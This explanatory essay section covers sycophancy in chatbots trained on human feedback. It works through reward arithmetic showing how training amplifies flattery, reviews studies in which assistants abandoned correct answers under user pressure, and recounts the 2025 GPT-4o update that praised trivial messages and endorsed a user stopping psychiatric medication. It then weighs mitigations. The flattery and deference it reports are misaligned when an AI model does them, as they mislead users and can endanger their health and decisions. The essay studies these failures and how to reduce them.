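Training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater picks the flattering reply 55% of the time when the reward difference is 0.21. But a policy that maximises this reward under a drift penalty with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.21/0.1), or about 8.2. If the model originally gave the two replies equally often, it gives the flattering one 89% of the time after training.

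### Sycophancy in real chatbots

Sycophancy is when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it, and gave up correct answers when the user asked "are you sure?". They also leaned towards answers the user had hinted at, and repeated users' mistakes.

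Sharma and colleagues then examined comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. Both the human raters and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic reply to a truthful one. This supports the explanation in the example, since raters are least likely to see through a well-written reply. It doesn't show that raters usually prefer flattery, but the calculation with the drift penalty suggests that a model can learn to flatter even if they don't. Perez and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, had already found that training on human feedback made a model more likely to repeat the answer its user preferred, so sycophancy doesn't come only from the text the model first learned from.

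A larger demonstration followed on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users reported that it praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. It congratulated one user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

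The business plan example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward comes from raters who can check the plan, so it favours the honest reply by 0.28, while the thumbs ratings reflect only pleasantness and favour flattery by 0.7. The combined reward favours flattery once the thumbs ratings make up more than 29% of it, even though the main reward has not changed. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company can test it by repeating the training without the thumbs ratings. OpenAI also admitted that it had not tested adequately for sycophancy and had released the update despite testers' doubts.

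*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) complicates the idea that reward models simply learn to favour flattery. The researchers trained a small reward model 25 times on different parts of two collections of people's choices between chatbot replies. Each choice was in the training data for 20 of these models and missing for the other five. By comparing the two groups, the researchers could distinguish choices the models had memorised from choices they predicted from general rules.

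The models learned crude general rules. They favoured long replies and replies that did what the user asked, and they had to memorise cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. Three measures of sycophancy made little difference overall. The models were even worse than usual at predicting new choices in which people preferred a reply that accepted the user's view without question, so they had not learned to favour such replies in general.

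This is evidence that those reward models don't simply favour agreement, but they could still reward flattery for another reason. A model that has learned to reward compliance will also reward praise when a user asks for it. Verhoeven and colleagues also used language models to label the replies, which may have missed subtle flattery.

Measuring progress is difficult because researchers mean different things by sycophancy. In 2026, Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. They found broad agreement that the problem is serious, but not on which behaviours count as sycophancy. Companies now publish their own figures. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Such figures are useful for comparing two models on the same test, but they don't measure how often either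 one flatters people in everyday use.

### Better judgements of tone and truth

Telling raters who is speaking to whom, and why, would solve the problem of the train request. The raters in Zhao and Hawkins' experiment had this information and used it to some extent. The reward model must receive it too, or it will learn the averages again.

Context doesn't help a rater who cannot judge the business plan, because knowing who wrote it doesn't reveal whether it will work. Context might even do harm, since the assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested judged work more generously when told that the user was its author.

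Separate questions about tone and accuracy would keep a pleasant manner from hiding a factual error in a single overall score. Torne and colleagues' robots learned more from separate judgements of qualities such as speed and hygiene than from overall verdicts. Here, though, the benefit comes from sending the two questions to different judges, because a rater who credits both replies with an accuracy of 0.8 will do the same on a separate form, and may add a little for the friendlier one. If an accountant checked the plan's figures while an ordinary rater judged the tone, the honest reply would win again, by 0.76 to 0.48. The developer must still choose how much each score counts. The two replies differ by 0.7 on each quality, in opposite directions, so the honest one wins only if accuracy counts for more than half.

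Demonstrations can also help where the truth is known. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) trained models on artificial examples of disagreeing with users' false statements, and the models became less sycophantic on new prompts.

Raters can later learn things they were unable to check at first. Someone who enjoyed hearing that their business plan was excellent may see that reply differently after six months without a customer. In the example, a delayed judgement would move the accuracy scores from 0.8 each towards 1.0 and 0.3. A randomised study by María Victoria Carro (2024) gives some reason to think that people's lasting opinion of flattery is worse than their immediate reaction. Participants trusted an assistant less when it was sycophantic.

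A delayed judgement is hard to learn from. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and refers to one reply, while a judgement made after six months reflects many conversations, the user's decisions and luck. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and users who lost interest won't respond. Delay is more practical for advice that the user can test within a day, such as how to fix a program. Waiting would not help with undeserved praise for a poem, because the poet may never discover that it was undeserved.

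Users could also set their own norms, for instance by asking for blunt criticism or formal address. This is more accurate than guessing from someone's age or country, since age explained little of the variation in the Enron ratings. Inferring the norm from a user's approval is riskier. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2026 that features that adapt an assistant to one person over repeated sessions can make it more sycophantic about that person's feelings and decisions.

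Even an explicit request can produce flattery if it changes the weights. Suppose the owner of the business plan asks for kindness, and the developer's program raises the weight of pleasantness from 0.3 to 0.6. The flattering reply now wins by 0.66 to 0.52, although the accuracy scores are correct. A safer design would discard every reply that scores below 0.9 for accuracy and choose among the rest according to the user's wishes. Anthropic's written principles for Claude take a similar position, that Claude should word things diplomatically without being less honest. The owner could then ask for a gentle answer and still learn that the plan is weak, provided that someone had been able to check it.
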